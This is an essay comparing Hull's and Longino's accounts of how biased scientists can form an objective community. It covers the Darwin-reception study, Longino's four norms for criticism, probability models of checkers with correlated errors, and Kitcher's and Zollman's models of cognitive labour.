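The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die, not because they are convinced. If he was right, mutual checking is much less useful than Hull supposed, since critics could expose an error without changing the minds of those who made it. Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea in "Planck's Principle" (1978), using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *Origin of Species*. According to Hektoen International, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when the book appeared, to 1869.

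Among the great majority of scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it. The few who still held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, so Hektoen International's conclusion that age had no influence is a little too strong. Planck's remark that new theories prevail as their opponents die seems to fit a stubborn minority, but the community did not have to wait for their deaths.

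One can quibble with the result, because older scientists were more likely to die during the decade, and someone who died unconvinced in 1863 had no chance to change his mind in 1867. Counting such people as opponents would exaggerate the effect of age, and leaving them out would understate it. But Planck's own career doesn't support his claim very well either. His early work on heat won general acceptance little more than ten years after his first failed attempts to get it noticed. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped bring this about, was fourteen years older than Planck.

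Geologists behaved in almost the opposite way to Planck's principle when they accepted that the continents move. Of 96 North American earth scientists active in the 1960s and early 1970s, those who adopted the idea by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. The idea was still close to heresy, and holding it was less risky for an established scientist. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, the gap narrowed and then reversed. This fits Hull's general picture quite well, because career interests affected who accepted the idea first, and most of the field accepted it when the evidence came in.

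All these theories succeeded, however, and if elderly opponents had permanently suppressed a good theory, it would not appear in studies of successful ones. Eminence may also matter more than age. After leading researchers in the life sciences died, their collaborators published much less, while outsiders and newcomers published more in the same fields. Some of the outsiders and newcomers may have had good ideas all along but seen little point in challenging someone so eminent.

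The Darwin study counts against one part of Hull's theory, because it supports Heyes's objection that ideas do not usually succeed because their opponents die. But it also supports the thesis about objectivity, which depends on scientists being able to change their minds. The study does not show why they changed their minds, since a naturalist might have accepted evolution because of Darwin's arguments or because his friends had accepted it.

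### Fifty frauds in 20,000 projects

Hull's evidence that scientists seldom cheat came from outside systematics. He cites Raub's count of fifty serious frauds in 20,000 projects, and says that most of the fifty involved things like sloppy record keeping and the rest were outright falsification of data.

The figure includes only detected frauds. To estimate the total, one has to divide it by the proportion of frauds detected, which nobody knew. If the institutes detected every fraud, one project in 400 was fraudulent. If they detected a tenth, the rate was one in 40, and if they detected a hundredth, it was one in four.

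This uncertainty is particularly damaging to Hull, because his theory is about detection. A low count of frauds could mean that scientists behave honestly because they expect their rivals to catch them, or that rivals rarely catch anyone, since a field where nobody checked anything would record no fraud at all. Hull's comparison with other professions has the same problem. It works only if fraud is about equally likely to be detected in each profession, and hardly anybody checks a laboratory's notebooks the way auditors check a company's accounts every year.

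Raub's figure also leaves out much of what Hull called lying, which included careless work that other scientists relied on. In the invented case, Marsh's misleading measurements of frozen blood would not have been among the fifty, though Ferrer lost a year because of them.

### Farris's charge

In the preface to *Science as a Process*, Hull admitted that he had biases and career goals, and that he had not tried to neutralise the effect of the goals. He wanted other people to accept his view of science, just as his theory said scientists want others to accept their views. He thought there might be no such thing as objectivity in the abstract, but that there could be "third-party objectivity". He had no strong preference in most of the systematists' disputes, and where he had one he said so. As a sign of his fairness, he mentioned that members of all the camps thought he had treated their enemies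 too gently. He was confident that somebody would point out any lapses.

James Farris, a leading cladist, called Hull's book "heavily fictionalized" in *Processed science* (2018), especially on the debates between pheneticists and cladists. He charged that Hull had routinely suppressed or altered information unfavourable to the pheneticists, and had misrepresented both how people behaved and what they argued in print. The quarrel was already under way in 1989, when Farris and Norman Platnick published "Lord of the Flies: The Systematist as Study Animal". In 1990 Hull replied to a separate article by Farris in "Farris on Haeckel, History, and Hull". Hull died in 2010, so he could not answer the 2018 attack.

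Hull's test of fairness does little to answer this charge. Suppose accounts are scored from 0, wholly favourable to the cladists, to 10, wholly favourable to the pheneticists. If cladists will accept nothing above 2 and pheneticists nothing below 8, an account at 3, 5 or 7 will annoy both sides. Complaints from both sides therefore show that Hull had not fully joined either, but he could still have leaned towards the pheneticists. Equal gentleness would not answer Farris's complaint either, because the complaint is about facts. Hull could have been equally polite to everyone and still have misreported what a paper said.

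Farris was not a neutral witness, however. He was one of the people in the story, and he had an interest in how readers would remember his side. He had also read some of the book before publication. Hull thanks him, Nelson and Platnick in the preface for commenting on the parts about cladistic analysis, and says that Sokal and the cladist E. O. Wiley read the whole first half. With readers from both camps, Hull would have found it risky to invent much, though he could have ignored their corrections.

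Farris's partisanship is a reason to check his charge rather than dismiss it. On Hull's theory, a hostile expert is the person most likely to find a mistake, though not the best person to decide whether it is one. Somebody from neither camp can compare the published papers with Hull's account of them. Until that is done, Hull's story of who behaved badly remains disputed evidence, especially where it flatters the pheneticists. The refereeing study is less vulnerable to the charge because it draws on editorial records, although its results could still depend on Hull's judgement of who belonged to which camp. The Darwin study and the fraud figure have nothing to do with the quarrel.

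### One field, one history

Systematics shows that bitter rivals can check one another's work. In 1980 and 1981 *Systematic Zoology* published several analyses of the Leptopodomorpha, a group of bugs, to examine how well classifications based on different kinds of data about the same animals agree. Randall Schuh and John Polhemus published one analysis in 1980. Sokal and F. James Rohlf re-examined the case in 1981, and the same issue carried a further analysis by Schuh and Farris. Both sides were able to publish their arguments about the same bugs, whatever the referees thought of one another.

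The central dispute was about what classifications are for, which no factual discovery could settle. Systematists now largely agree that their trees should display evolutionary relationships, as the cladists wanted, but this does not show that mutual checking exposed an error in the pheneticists' aim. The cladists may have had better arguments, better recruits, or both. Hull's premise that rival claims can be tested against the world applied to only some of the dispute, so the cladists' success is poor evidence that his mechanism selects true claims.

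Hull's evidence also risks circularity, because he took many of his explanatory ideas from comparative biology and tested them on comparative biologists. Mishler, in *Phylogenetic Analogies in the Conceptual Development of Science*, called this a "cozy relationship". Someone who already thinks in terms of lineages and demes may pick out the episodes that look like them. Independent records such as the journal's files help to guard against this, but Hull did not always have them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had argued that quarrels over priority are rational between rival research programmes and mere vanity within one. Hull expected rational self-interest to produce them in both places. He said that they seemed equally common in both, but admitted that this was only his impression and that nobody had collected systematic data.

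Even perfect records of systematics could not test Hull's prediction that science changes fastest where it divides into competing groups. Systematics had factions and changed quickly, but it might have changed just as quickly without them. Heyes also complains that systematists are unusual scientists, which would make it even harder to generalise from them. A proper test would compare many fields, some divided and some not, and measure how long each took to abandon claims that later proved false.

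## Longino's four norms for criticism

Competing groups look for errors in the claims they disagree about, but they have less reason to examine what they agree on. This problem most concerned the American philosopher Helen Longino. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that a community needs critics who do not share its background assumptions, and she set out the conditions under which such critics can change its beliefs.

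### From data to hypothesis

Longino calls her position contextual empiricism. She thinks that observation and experiment give the firmest grounds for judging a theory, but that data do not show by themselves what they are evidence for. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she gives the example of a hormone correlated with some kind of behaviour. The correlation supports the claim that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones control the processes in which they occur. If one assumes instead that the hormone is a by-product of those processes, it does not. Measuring the correlation more carefully will not help to choose between the two assumptions.

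The gap exists because hypotheses go beyond the data. Longino writes in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that data may consist of correlations while hypotheses are about causes, so no purely formal rule leads from one to the other. A background assumption has to connect them.

Scientists rarely state these assumptions, and they find it hard to notice one that everybody around them shares. Longino's 1990 book distinguishes evidential from conceptual criticism (Prindle Institute, 2017). In evidential criticism, scientists check whether an experiment was clean and whether the data support the conclusion. In conceptual criticism, they question the assumptions that made the data seem relevant. A colleague who also believes that hormones control behaviour can do excellent evidential criticism of the hormone study, but conceptual criticism will probably have to come from someone who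 doesn't share that belief.

Social values can enter science through these assumptions, and Longino does not think any method is guaranteed to keep them out. She therefore does not require objective science to be completely free of values. In a passage quoted in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* (Wray 1999), she describes the task of objectivity as blocking "the influence of subjective preferences at the level of background beliefs". Only people with different preferences are likely to see where that influence lies, so objectivity requires their criticism.

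### Man the hunter and woman the gatherer

One case in Longino's book concerns human evolution. In 1968 the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore published *Man the Hunter*, a collection of papers from a 1966 symposium. According to Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather*, the volume argued that hunting drove human evolution and gave our species its distinctive features. In the 1970s feminist scientists developed a rival account, "woman the gatherer", in which women's search for plant food was central.

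Suppose an archaeologist finds a sharpened stone near some early human bones. The stone is consistent with the view that men's hunting shaped the species and also with the view that women's gathering did. She will probably take it for a weapon or a butcher's knife if she assumes the hunting view, but she may take it for a tool to dig up roots and open seed pods if she assumes the gathering view.

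The feminist critics were not impartial. Rolin (2021) points out in *Tensions among Ideals* that both accounts assumed the behaviour of one sex was central to the evolution of the whole species, and that neither assumption was apparent from the evidence. The critics helped by making a different assumption, because defenders of the first account then had to argue for something they had taken for granted.

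### The norms

Critics cannot help if nobody hears them, or if the people who hear them never change their minds. Longino therefore lists four features that a community needs for transformative criticism, the kind that can change its beliefs, including its background assumptions. In the 1996 version, which Longino gives in her paper on cognitive values, they are as follows:

1. Public venues: the community must have publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
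2. Uptake: the community must do more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs and theories must change over time in response to criticism.
3. Public standards: there must be publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories, hypotheses and observational practices. Critics appeal to these to show that their objections matter to the community's goals.
4. Tempered equality: members must have equal intellectual authority. Any consensus must come from critical dialogue that represents all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or from the exclusion of dissenters.

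In her 1990 book, Longino wrote of "shared" standards and a community's responsiveness to criticism, which she later called public standards and uptake. The wording of the third norm hardly changed between 1996 and 2002. The fourth norm changed more. In 1990 Longino wanted equal authority "among qualified practitioners", and the philosopher Alvin Goldman complained that she had not explained the qualification. In 1996 she dropped the phrase but said that the norm does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of their record or training. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she called the norm "tempered equality". Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, take it to mean that a person's authority may depend on intellectual capacity and education.

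A community can meet any three of these norms and still fail the remaining one. Suppose soil scientists at two hundred institutes all measure acidity with the same faulty probe. Anyone who writes to a colleague about a mistake gets a fair hearing, whatever her rank, and the colleague corrects his work by standards they both accept. But the journals print only new findings, and conferences leave no time for questions. A student who discovers the fault can persuade the few people she writes to, while everyone else keeps using the probe. Some critics of man the hunter had a similar problem. According to IAI's *The myth of man the hunter*, they often published in new feminist journals such as *Signs* rather than in the leading anthropological ones, which limited their influence on the field.

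Imagine a medical society that prints every critical letter, gives a nurse's letter as much space as a professor's and has clear rules for judging clinical trials. Several letters show, by those rules, that a common operation does no good. The society thanks the writers but reprints its surgical guidelines unchanged for twenty years. It has venues, standards and equality, but no uptake, because the criticism changes neither what it recommends nor how confidently it recommends it. Longino says in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that when a critic shows that an assumption lacks firm support, people must give it up only if it conflicts with data they accept or with their other assumptions, values or goals. Otherwise, they must admit that it is open to doubt and hold it less confidently.

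A club of dream interpreters might lack public standards. Its members meet every week, let everybody speak, defer to nobody and often change their minds after an objection, but they have never agreed on what makes one interpretation better than another. If one member complains that an interpretation ignores the dreamer's childhood, and another that it is gloomy, neither can show that the complaint matters to the club's purpose, so the members' opinions drift towards whatever the last speaker said.

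Finally, an observatory may publish its standards, hold regular seminars and revise its results whenever its astronomers find a mistake, but forbid its technicians to speak. The technicians know that the detector reads too high on damp nights. The observatory fails the norm of tempered equality because they are qualified to judge the detector and only their rank keeps them silent. It could let them speak about the detector without giving them equal authority on the theory of galaxies.

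### Hull and Longino compared

Hull and Longino agree that biased individuals can form an objective community, but they differ on what makes people criticise one another. Hull's scientists check a rival's work because they want credit and because a false result can ruin their own research. Longino concentrates on the community's obligation to hear its critics and says much less about why anyone would criticise. Her norms could therefore produce venues for criticism that nobody uses. Under one version of the first norm, described in *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn 2001), a community should value criticism as highly as original research, which would give even Hull's ambitious scientists a reason to write it.

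Hull and Longino also want different kinds of diversity. Hull needed scientists whose biases and career interests differ, and he expected competition between research groups to supply them. Longino needs people with different background assumptions, which she thinks often come from different social values. Rolin separates cognitive diversity, such as differences in theory, method or perspective, from social diversity, such as differences in gender, nationality or political values. Whether social diversity produces useful cognitive diversity is an empirical question. Competition for credit can also produce cognitive diversity. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that an ambitious scientist may work on an unpromising theory because she will get more credit if it turns out to be true. But this will not help her notice an assumption that all the available theories share.

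Hull mainly wanted to explain how science works, whereas Longino says what a community must be like before its consensus can count as knowledge. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose view is in this respect closer to Hull's, objected that Longino's norms only help individuals reason better. She thought a community could choose the right theory even if none of its members reasoned well or saw the whole picture. Wray replied that people can recognise this sort of rationality only after the chosen theory has succeeded, whereas a scientist can ask herself today whether she has answered her critics. The reply works less well against Hull, because a community can also check in advance whether its rewards favour people who find errors.

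Hull and Longino differ most sharply over biases that everyone in a community shares. Hull hoped that conflicting career interests would expose such biases, though he did not explain how. Longino thinks that a community may have excellent procedures against personal quirks and still shield the assumptions that all its members hold. The procedures may even reinforce those assumptions, because the assumptions persist despite so much criticism. For example, anthropologists in 1965 might have argued fiercely about whether early men hunted large or small animals, with each side carefully checking the other's bones and dates. The longer they argued, the safer it would have seemed to believe that men's hunting drove human evolution, although neither side had tested that belief.

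Longino's remedy is criticism from outside the community, but the right critics may live too far away or not have been born yet. She therefore distinguishes two senses of justification. A claim is justified in the narrow sense if it survives criticism from every perspective within the community, and in the broad sense if it also survives criticism from every perspective outside it. A community can work towards broad justification but can never be sure that it has achieved it.

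Hull's and Longino's accounts disagree about the following case. Two laboratories want to explain why honeybees are dying in a valley. One blames a mite and the other an insecticide. Each wants to prove the other wrong, each relies on the other's counts of dead bees, and both can test their ideas by treating some hives for mites and moving others away from the sprayed fields. After five years the mite laboratory concedes that the insecticide is responsible. Throughout, both laboratories have ignored the local beekeepers, who have kept careful records for decades, and the journals have refused to print the beekeepers' letters.

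The conclusion meets Hull's standard of objectivity because each laboratory had the motive and the means to expose the other's bias, but it falls short of Longino's because the community shut out people with relevant knowledge. Hull's verdict seems right for the bias that divided the laboratories. But both laboratories may have assumed that the valley had never lost so many bees before farmers began to spray, and the beekeepers' records could show that it had. The best argument for letting the beekeepers speak is that nobody can tell beforehand whether their records contain such evidence.

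### Is objectivity only agreement?

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino's objectivity is only agreement among peers, by standards they have chosen. Freedman accepts this as the best idea of objectivity anyone can offer, but she denies that Longino can claim that diverse communities form a more accurate picture of the world. A theory that survives criticism from all sides has met the community's standards, but those standards may be bad, and communities have often agreed on theories that turned out to be false. Freedman concludes that the real reason to want diverse scientists is political, because science will then take account of more people's needs.

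Longino answers that the world resists bad standards. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she calls the fit between a representation and the thing it represents "conformation". Conformation comes in degrees and depends on what the representation is for, so a street map and a relief map can both fit the same town. But a community cannot make a map fit by agreeing that it does. In a line Freedman quotes, Longino writes, "Hunger pangs are not banished on the say-so of tea leaves". Freedman objects that Longino assumes that the world resists bad standards and never argues for it.

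Freedman is right about that, but Hull's account needs the same assumption. Freedman grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot an unwarranted assumption, which is already an epistemic benefit, meaning one that concerns knowledge and not fairness. She also wants a guarantee that the community's standards are not wrongheaded. No way of organising research could guarantee that, so this is not a particular fault of Longino's.

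Agreement that follows criticism is also worth more than agreement without it, such as that among the physicists who first confirmed N-rays, because a claim that survives criticism has passed a test it might have failed.

Wray had answered an earlier form of the charge ten years before Freedman wrote. Kitcher had accused Longino of relativism because, he said, she identified truth with what certain communities accept. Wray replied that, in Longino's account, observers have to agree on some categories before their reports can serve as data, but their agreement does not make a conclusion true or turn it into knowledge. To count as knowledge, a representation must also fit what people observe and help them carry out practical projects. Longino leaves truth out of the definition because scientists express much of what they know in models, and a model such as the wire model of DNA is neither true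 nor false.

Wray's reply refutes the idea that a community can know something simply by agreeing on it, but doesn't settle what to say when two communities with different standards reach incompatible results. Freedman calls the relativism that follows benign, but it would be less benign if the communities were setting the safe dose of a drug.

The philosopher Louise Antony raised a related doubt, that talking to other people can strengthen a bias as easily as remove it. Wray replied that Longino recommended only interaction governed by her norms, not social interaction as such. He cited work by the sociologist Joseph Ben-David which suggests that decentralised university systems respond to criticism and innovation better than centralised ones. This supports the claim that organisation affects uptake, though a system can also respond quickly to a bad idea.

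### Must a community answer every dissenter?

Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS. His doubts drew attention to a few dissident scientists, whom most AIDS researchers regarded as cranks. Levisohn uses the episode against Longino. If objectivity depends on how inclusive a community is, then shutting the dissidents out lowered AIDS researchers' score on an "objectivity-index" and made their theory less objective. Levisohn objects that people believe the theory is correct because of what the virus does, not because they admire virologists' openness. He adds that Mbeki seems to have backed down under pressure from international agencies rather than because anyone convinced him, which looks like the exercise of power that the fourth norm forbids.

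Levisohn mentions in a note that Longino distinguishes objectivity from truth, and this distinction greatly weakens his objection. A community can treat a dissenter unfairly and still be right about the virus. Outsiders who cannot study the virus themselves could use the community's score on the index to judge how far to trust its procedures. The pressure on Mbeki is a separate matter, because it came long after virologists had reached their conclusion.

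The norms also do not oblige a community to answer everybody. Longino says that, under public standards, a community need only attend to criticism that affects its goals. She forbids the *arbitrary* exclusion of a point of view. Whether HIV causes AIDS is clearly a relevant question, so researchers owed those who denied it a reply, but not agreement or the same reply every year. Longino also wants criticism to provide "genuine and mutual checks", which a dissenter does not do if he never responds to the answers he gets.

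This defence is less effective against people who manufacture doubt. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research and publicity to sustain doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. If a company can produce a plausible new objection in a day and a scientist needs a month to answer it, twelve days' work by the company will occupy the scientist for a year, even if nobody believes any of the objections. Public standards allow her to dismiss the worst objections, but only after she has read them.

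Rolin discusses Daniel Hicks's proposal that participants in scientific debate must act in good faith as well as follow the rules. They may not reject the principles behind the rules, which for Hicks include the equal formal standing of all members and room for reasonable disagreement. This would exclude a racist who wants a hearing for himself but would deny one to others. It is less useful against a tobacco company, which can claim to support equality and open debate. Bad faith is also difficult to prove, and some AIDS dissidents may have been sincere.

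Part of the harm comes from delay, which a community can reduce without silencing anyone. A health ministry can distribute medicine while dissidents still object, and journals can keep printing objections and replies. That would not have persuaded Mbeki, but it removes one supposed conflict between open criticism and urgent action.

Levisohn also argues that if a community needs members who do not share its assumptions, then a feminist research community needs anti-feminists, which he calls paradoxical. Rolin replies that tempered equality does not protect speech that undermines it, so the norm does not support people who think that women do not deserve a hearing. But someone can doubt the gatherer account of human evolution and still think that women deserve a hearing. That account needed critics as much as the hunter account did, since it also took one sex's behaviour to be central.

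The argument about hunting has continued in this way. In 2023 Abigail Anderson and colleagues suggested that the idea of hunting as men's work is largely a myth, because women also hunted in many societies. Stewart-Williams's blog post *Is "Man the Hunter" a Myth?* describes a later paper that disputes their claim. Levisohn's conclusion is therefore less strange than he makes it sound, at least for critics who accept that their opponents may reply.

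### Who decides who is qualified?

Tempered equality gives more authority to people who know more, so somebody has to judge what people know. *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity* (Eigi 2019) summarises the philosopher Anna Leuschner's argument that this makes Longino's account circular. An objective community has to include all the relevant perspectives. It needs objective standards to decide which perspectives are relevant, but in Longino's account standards become objective only through criticism in an objective community. In practice, the established members will apply the standards they already have and exclude newcomers who reject them.

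Leuschner would break the circle politically, by having governments or institutions decide case by case who should belong, for instance through quotas for certain groups. Her model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Eigi replies that membership alone may not be enough. According to studies of public participation in science, experts sometimes limit the influence of the lay people they invite, or steer them towards a result chosen in advance.

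Following the philosopher Isabelle Peschard, Eigi suggests instead that to share standards, members have to recognise that they owe one another answers, but need not hold the same beliefs or know the same methods. Her example is the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2005. Indigenous peoples contributed what they knew about snow, ice and seasonal weather, and helped to write and review parts of the report, without first having to become climatologists. By this test the beekeepers would belong to the community that studies the dying bees, provided they and the laboratory scientists listened to each other.

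This largely answers the charge of circularity. A community can start with imperfect standards, admit a few critics, improve its standards with their help and then admit others it would earlier have turned away. Eigi's proposal is less helpful when forty groups want the twelve seats on a committee. Levisohn remarks that women count as a socially relevant group and green-eyed left-handers do not, but social relevance is a poor guide to who will notice a faulty assumption about a probe. Freedman would look at who benefits from the research and who bears its burdens. The philosopher Kristen Intemann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, wants people from "relevantly diverse social positions", whose experiences can make the scrutiny of assumptions more rigorous. She thinks the choice should depend on the subject, so a study of childbirth needs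 different critics from a study of soil.

However a community chooses, Rolin sees a trade-off between the third norm and the diversity that Longino wants. A community that requires critics to share many standards with the people they criticise will turn some useful critics away, but if they share too few, it will end up like the dream interpreters, unable to say which objections matter.

### Can shared standards carry a bias?

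Some standards may themselves favour one side. Scientists often prefer a theory that is consistent with accepted theories in other fields. If those theories neglect what females do, the preference will help new theories that neglect it too. Longino mentions feminist scientists who value novelty instead, partly because they suspect that the established frameworks were formed without them. She doubts that any neutral list of virtues would suit every context. She responds to the worry about bias by arguing that a community can criticise each standard in light of others that it temporarily holds fixed. For example, the community might question the preference for consistency because that preference led people to overlook data they should have explained.

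Lee and Schunn raise the harder problem that bias can affect how people apply standards nobody objects to. They describe an experiment in which people chose a manager for a construction company, a job that required both experience and a strong engineering background. When the male candidate had more education and less experience than the female one, people preferred him. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' sexes, only a minority chose the better-educated woman. Most people justified their choice by citing whichever qualification favoured the man. Each reason would have seemed respectable by itself, and the bias was visible only across many decisions.

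Another of their examples is less convincing. Researchers took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90 per cent of them, and referees complained of serious methodological flaws. But these journals rejected 80 per cent of all submissions, so referees who chose papers at random would have rejected about 80 per cent of the resubmitted articles too. The result is therefore better evidence that referees are inconsistent than that they favour famous institutions.

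Lee and Schunn also analysed 423 reviews from a cognitive science conference in 2007. About 13 per cent of the philosophy reviews contained inflammatory comments, compared with 7 per cent of the psychology reviews. The conference rejected 41 per cent of the philosophy papers and 20 per cent of the psychology papers. Lee and Schunn suggest that philosophers' harsh reviewing may have kept out papers from their own discipline. But the philosophy papers may also have been worse, and the study did not have reviewers from both disciplines judge the same papers.

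They think Longino can deal with such biases if she treats a verdict on someone's work as another hypothesis. A referee who calls a paper careless has drawn a conclusion from evidence, perhaps influenced by background assumptions about who does careful work. The community then needs members who differ in those assumptions. Appointing more women will not be enough, because women often hold the same stereotypes about women as men do. Telling people to be objective does not seem to help either. In one study, people showed more gender bias after answering questions about how objective they were.

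To follow this advice, a community would have to find out what its members unconsciously assume about one another, which would be difficult and intrusive. Removing authors' names is easier, but it is impossible for a career prize and does nothing about a referee who dislikes a method. Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and received 17 replies. At about 81 per cent of the journals, the editors knew who had written the papers they were judging. Half of the editors said they considered choosing a referee who disagreed with the author, as both Hull and Longino would advise. But about 63 per cent sometimes decided from a single review, so they had no second opinion that might have revealed the first referee's assumptions.

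## When biased checkers are reliable as a group

An editor who asks for a second review will catch more mistakes, but how many more depends on whether the two referees overlook the same things. Invented numbers show how much this matters. (How often real scientists catch errors is a separate question.)

### Ten checkers

Suppose ten people check claims for flaws, and each has a probability of 0.3 of finding any given flaw. Suppose also that they are independent, so one checker's failure to find a flaw does not affect the probability that another will miss it. Each misses the flaw with probability 0.7, so all ten miss it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The group therefore finds about 97 per cent of flaws, although each member misses most of them.

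Now suppose that 20 per cent of flaws are invisible to all ten checkers, perhaps because they share the background assumption that hides them, as Longino feared. Each checker finds any other flaw with probability 0.375, and so still finds 30 per cent of all flaws (0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3). Their individual records look the same as before. But the group now finds only 0.8 × (1 − 0.625¹⁰), or about 79 per cent. It misses 207 flaws in every thousand, where independent checkers would miss 28. The group will never find more than 80 per cent, however many checkers join.

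These checkers have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Comparing two of them would barely reveal this. If one has missed a flaw, the other misses it with probability 0.73, compared with 0.70 for independent checkers. But if all ten have missed it, an eleventh with the same blind spot will miss it about 99 times in 100. Ten clean reports from such a group are therefore weaker evidence than ten from independent checkers.

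More checkers do help when a flaw is merely hard to see. Suppose each checker has a 0.5 probability of finding each flaw in one half of the set and a 0.1 probability of finding each flaw in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but ten checkers find about 83 per cent of the flaws, and fifty would find more than 99 per cent.

When everyone in a group is blind to the same flaw, the remedy is a different kind of checker. An eleventh member with the usual blind spot raises the share of flaws the group finds from 79.3 to 79.5 per cent, while an outsider who finds 30 per cent of every kind of flaw raises it to about 85 per cent. Hull's rival camps can do better still. If five checkers are blind to one fifth of the flaws and the other five to a different fifth, together they find about 96 per cent, almost as many as independent checkers, even though each is still blind to a fifth of the flaws.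 The difference in biases that Hull assumes among scientists therefore adds about 17 percentage points in this example.

### Objections to sound claims

Critics also object to sound claims. If each of the ten checkers wrongly objects to a sound claim with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the probability that nobody objects is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. About 40 per cent of sound claims therefore draw at least one objection. With twenty checkers the figure would be 64 per cent.

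Suppose the ten checkers with the shared blind spot examine 1,000 claims, of which 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. They will find about 159 of the flaws and object to about 321 of the sound claims. If the community rejected every claim that drew an objection, it would lose about two sound claims for each flawed one it removed. If it ignored all objections, the checkers would have wasted their time. The community therefore needs a way to decide which objections are good.

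One way is to count the objections. If the community acts only when at least two checkers object, it will reject about 9 per cent of sound claims instead of 40, while the share of flaws it catches will fall only from 79 per cent to 75. But waiting for a majority would be a mistake, because most checkers miss most flaws, and six of the ten will object to only about one flaw in ten.

Counting objections works here because the false alarms are independent. If all ten checkers were instead prejudiced against the same 5 per cent of sound claims, each would raise as many false alarms as before, but they would all object to the same claims, and the count would make their mistake look like a consensus. A rule that requires two objections also discards the outsider's objection when she finds a flaw that the other ten cannot see, because no one else objects.

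In such cases somebody has to judge the objections on their merits. According to Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives*, open-minded judges, editors or jurors can limit the effects of bias on all sides of an argument. They must also be competent. If a judge decides four in five disputed claims correctly, the community will catch about 63 per cent of flaws and reject 8 per cent of sound claims, which is worse than if it acted on any two objections. A judge is worth having when she is very accurate, or when the checkers' errors are so similar that counting objections is useless.

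### Credit and the choice of method

The ten checkers all examine the same claims, but scientists also choose what to work on, and a community can miss the truth because nobody tried the method that would have found it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist rationally chooses it, and in Kitcher's story they have still not found the structure.

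He asked how a "philosopher-monarch" would assign the chemists. In one version of his model, n chemists who use a method succeed with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few chemists add the most. If there are N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

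With twenty chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the probability of success is 0.52 if everyone uses crystallography. The best division, with thirteen on crystallography and seven on toy models, raises it to 0.59. But in another version of the model, a method needs a critical mass of workers, and everyone should use the better method if it would take the whole community to realise its potential.

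Ambition can lead some chemists to choose the less promising method. Suppose the prize goes to a randomly chosen member of the successful team. A chemist who joins nineteen others in crystallography wins it with probability 0.026, while one who builds toy models alone wins it with probability 0.029, so somebody will switch. The switching stops when two chemists are building models, which raises the community's chance of success to about 0.56. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that Strevens considered a scheme that pays scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. In this example, his scheme would produce the ideal division of thirteen and seven.

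But these chemists know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it. Muldoon and Weisberg relaxed the second assumption in a computer simulation. They scattered 500 scientists over a surface 35 units square, where distance represented difficulty of communication, and let them choose between an easier and a harder project with equal prizes. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, a severe misallocation with so many scientists available. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. Each scientist saw only a few colleagues on the easier project and wrongly concluded that it needed more.

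Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. His chemists never mistake a wrong answer for a correct one and need nobody else to check, so the model can explain how selfishness spreads effort across methods but not how it exposes mistakes. This matters when a scientist can win the prize with a wrong answer. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kitcher's remark that vices "from greed to fraud" may play a constructive role. The post suggests that he would expect the risk to their careers to deter greedy scientists from fraud. That risk is a deterrent only if somebody is likely to catch them. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard complain that credit rewards speed over replicable results, and they cite a model by Remco Heesen that supports this. Ambition can therefore improve scientists' choice of projects while worsening the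 quality of their work.

### When communication spreads mistakes

Kitcher's chemists know in advance what each method can do, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who have to find out and who learn from one another's results. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, illustrate his model with clinicians choosing between two drugs. The old drug works for 50 per cent of patients and the new one for 50.1 per cent, but the clinicians don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every clinician gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she communicates with, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

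The problem is difficult because the new drug cures about 501 patients in 1,000 and the old one cures 500. Chance typically moves the number by about 16 in either direction, so an unlucky run can easily make the better drug look worse. If every clinician then abandons it, nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each clinician hears only from her two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong, because an unlucky run of results reached everyone at once. In a ring, a few clinicians were likely to miss those results and keep testing the new drug. The clinicians reason correctly in both cases, but sharing the same misleading data gives them correlated errors, even if they started with no shared bias.

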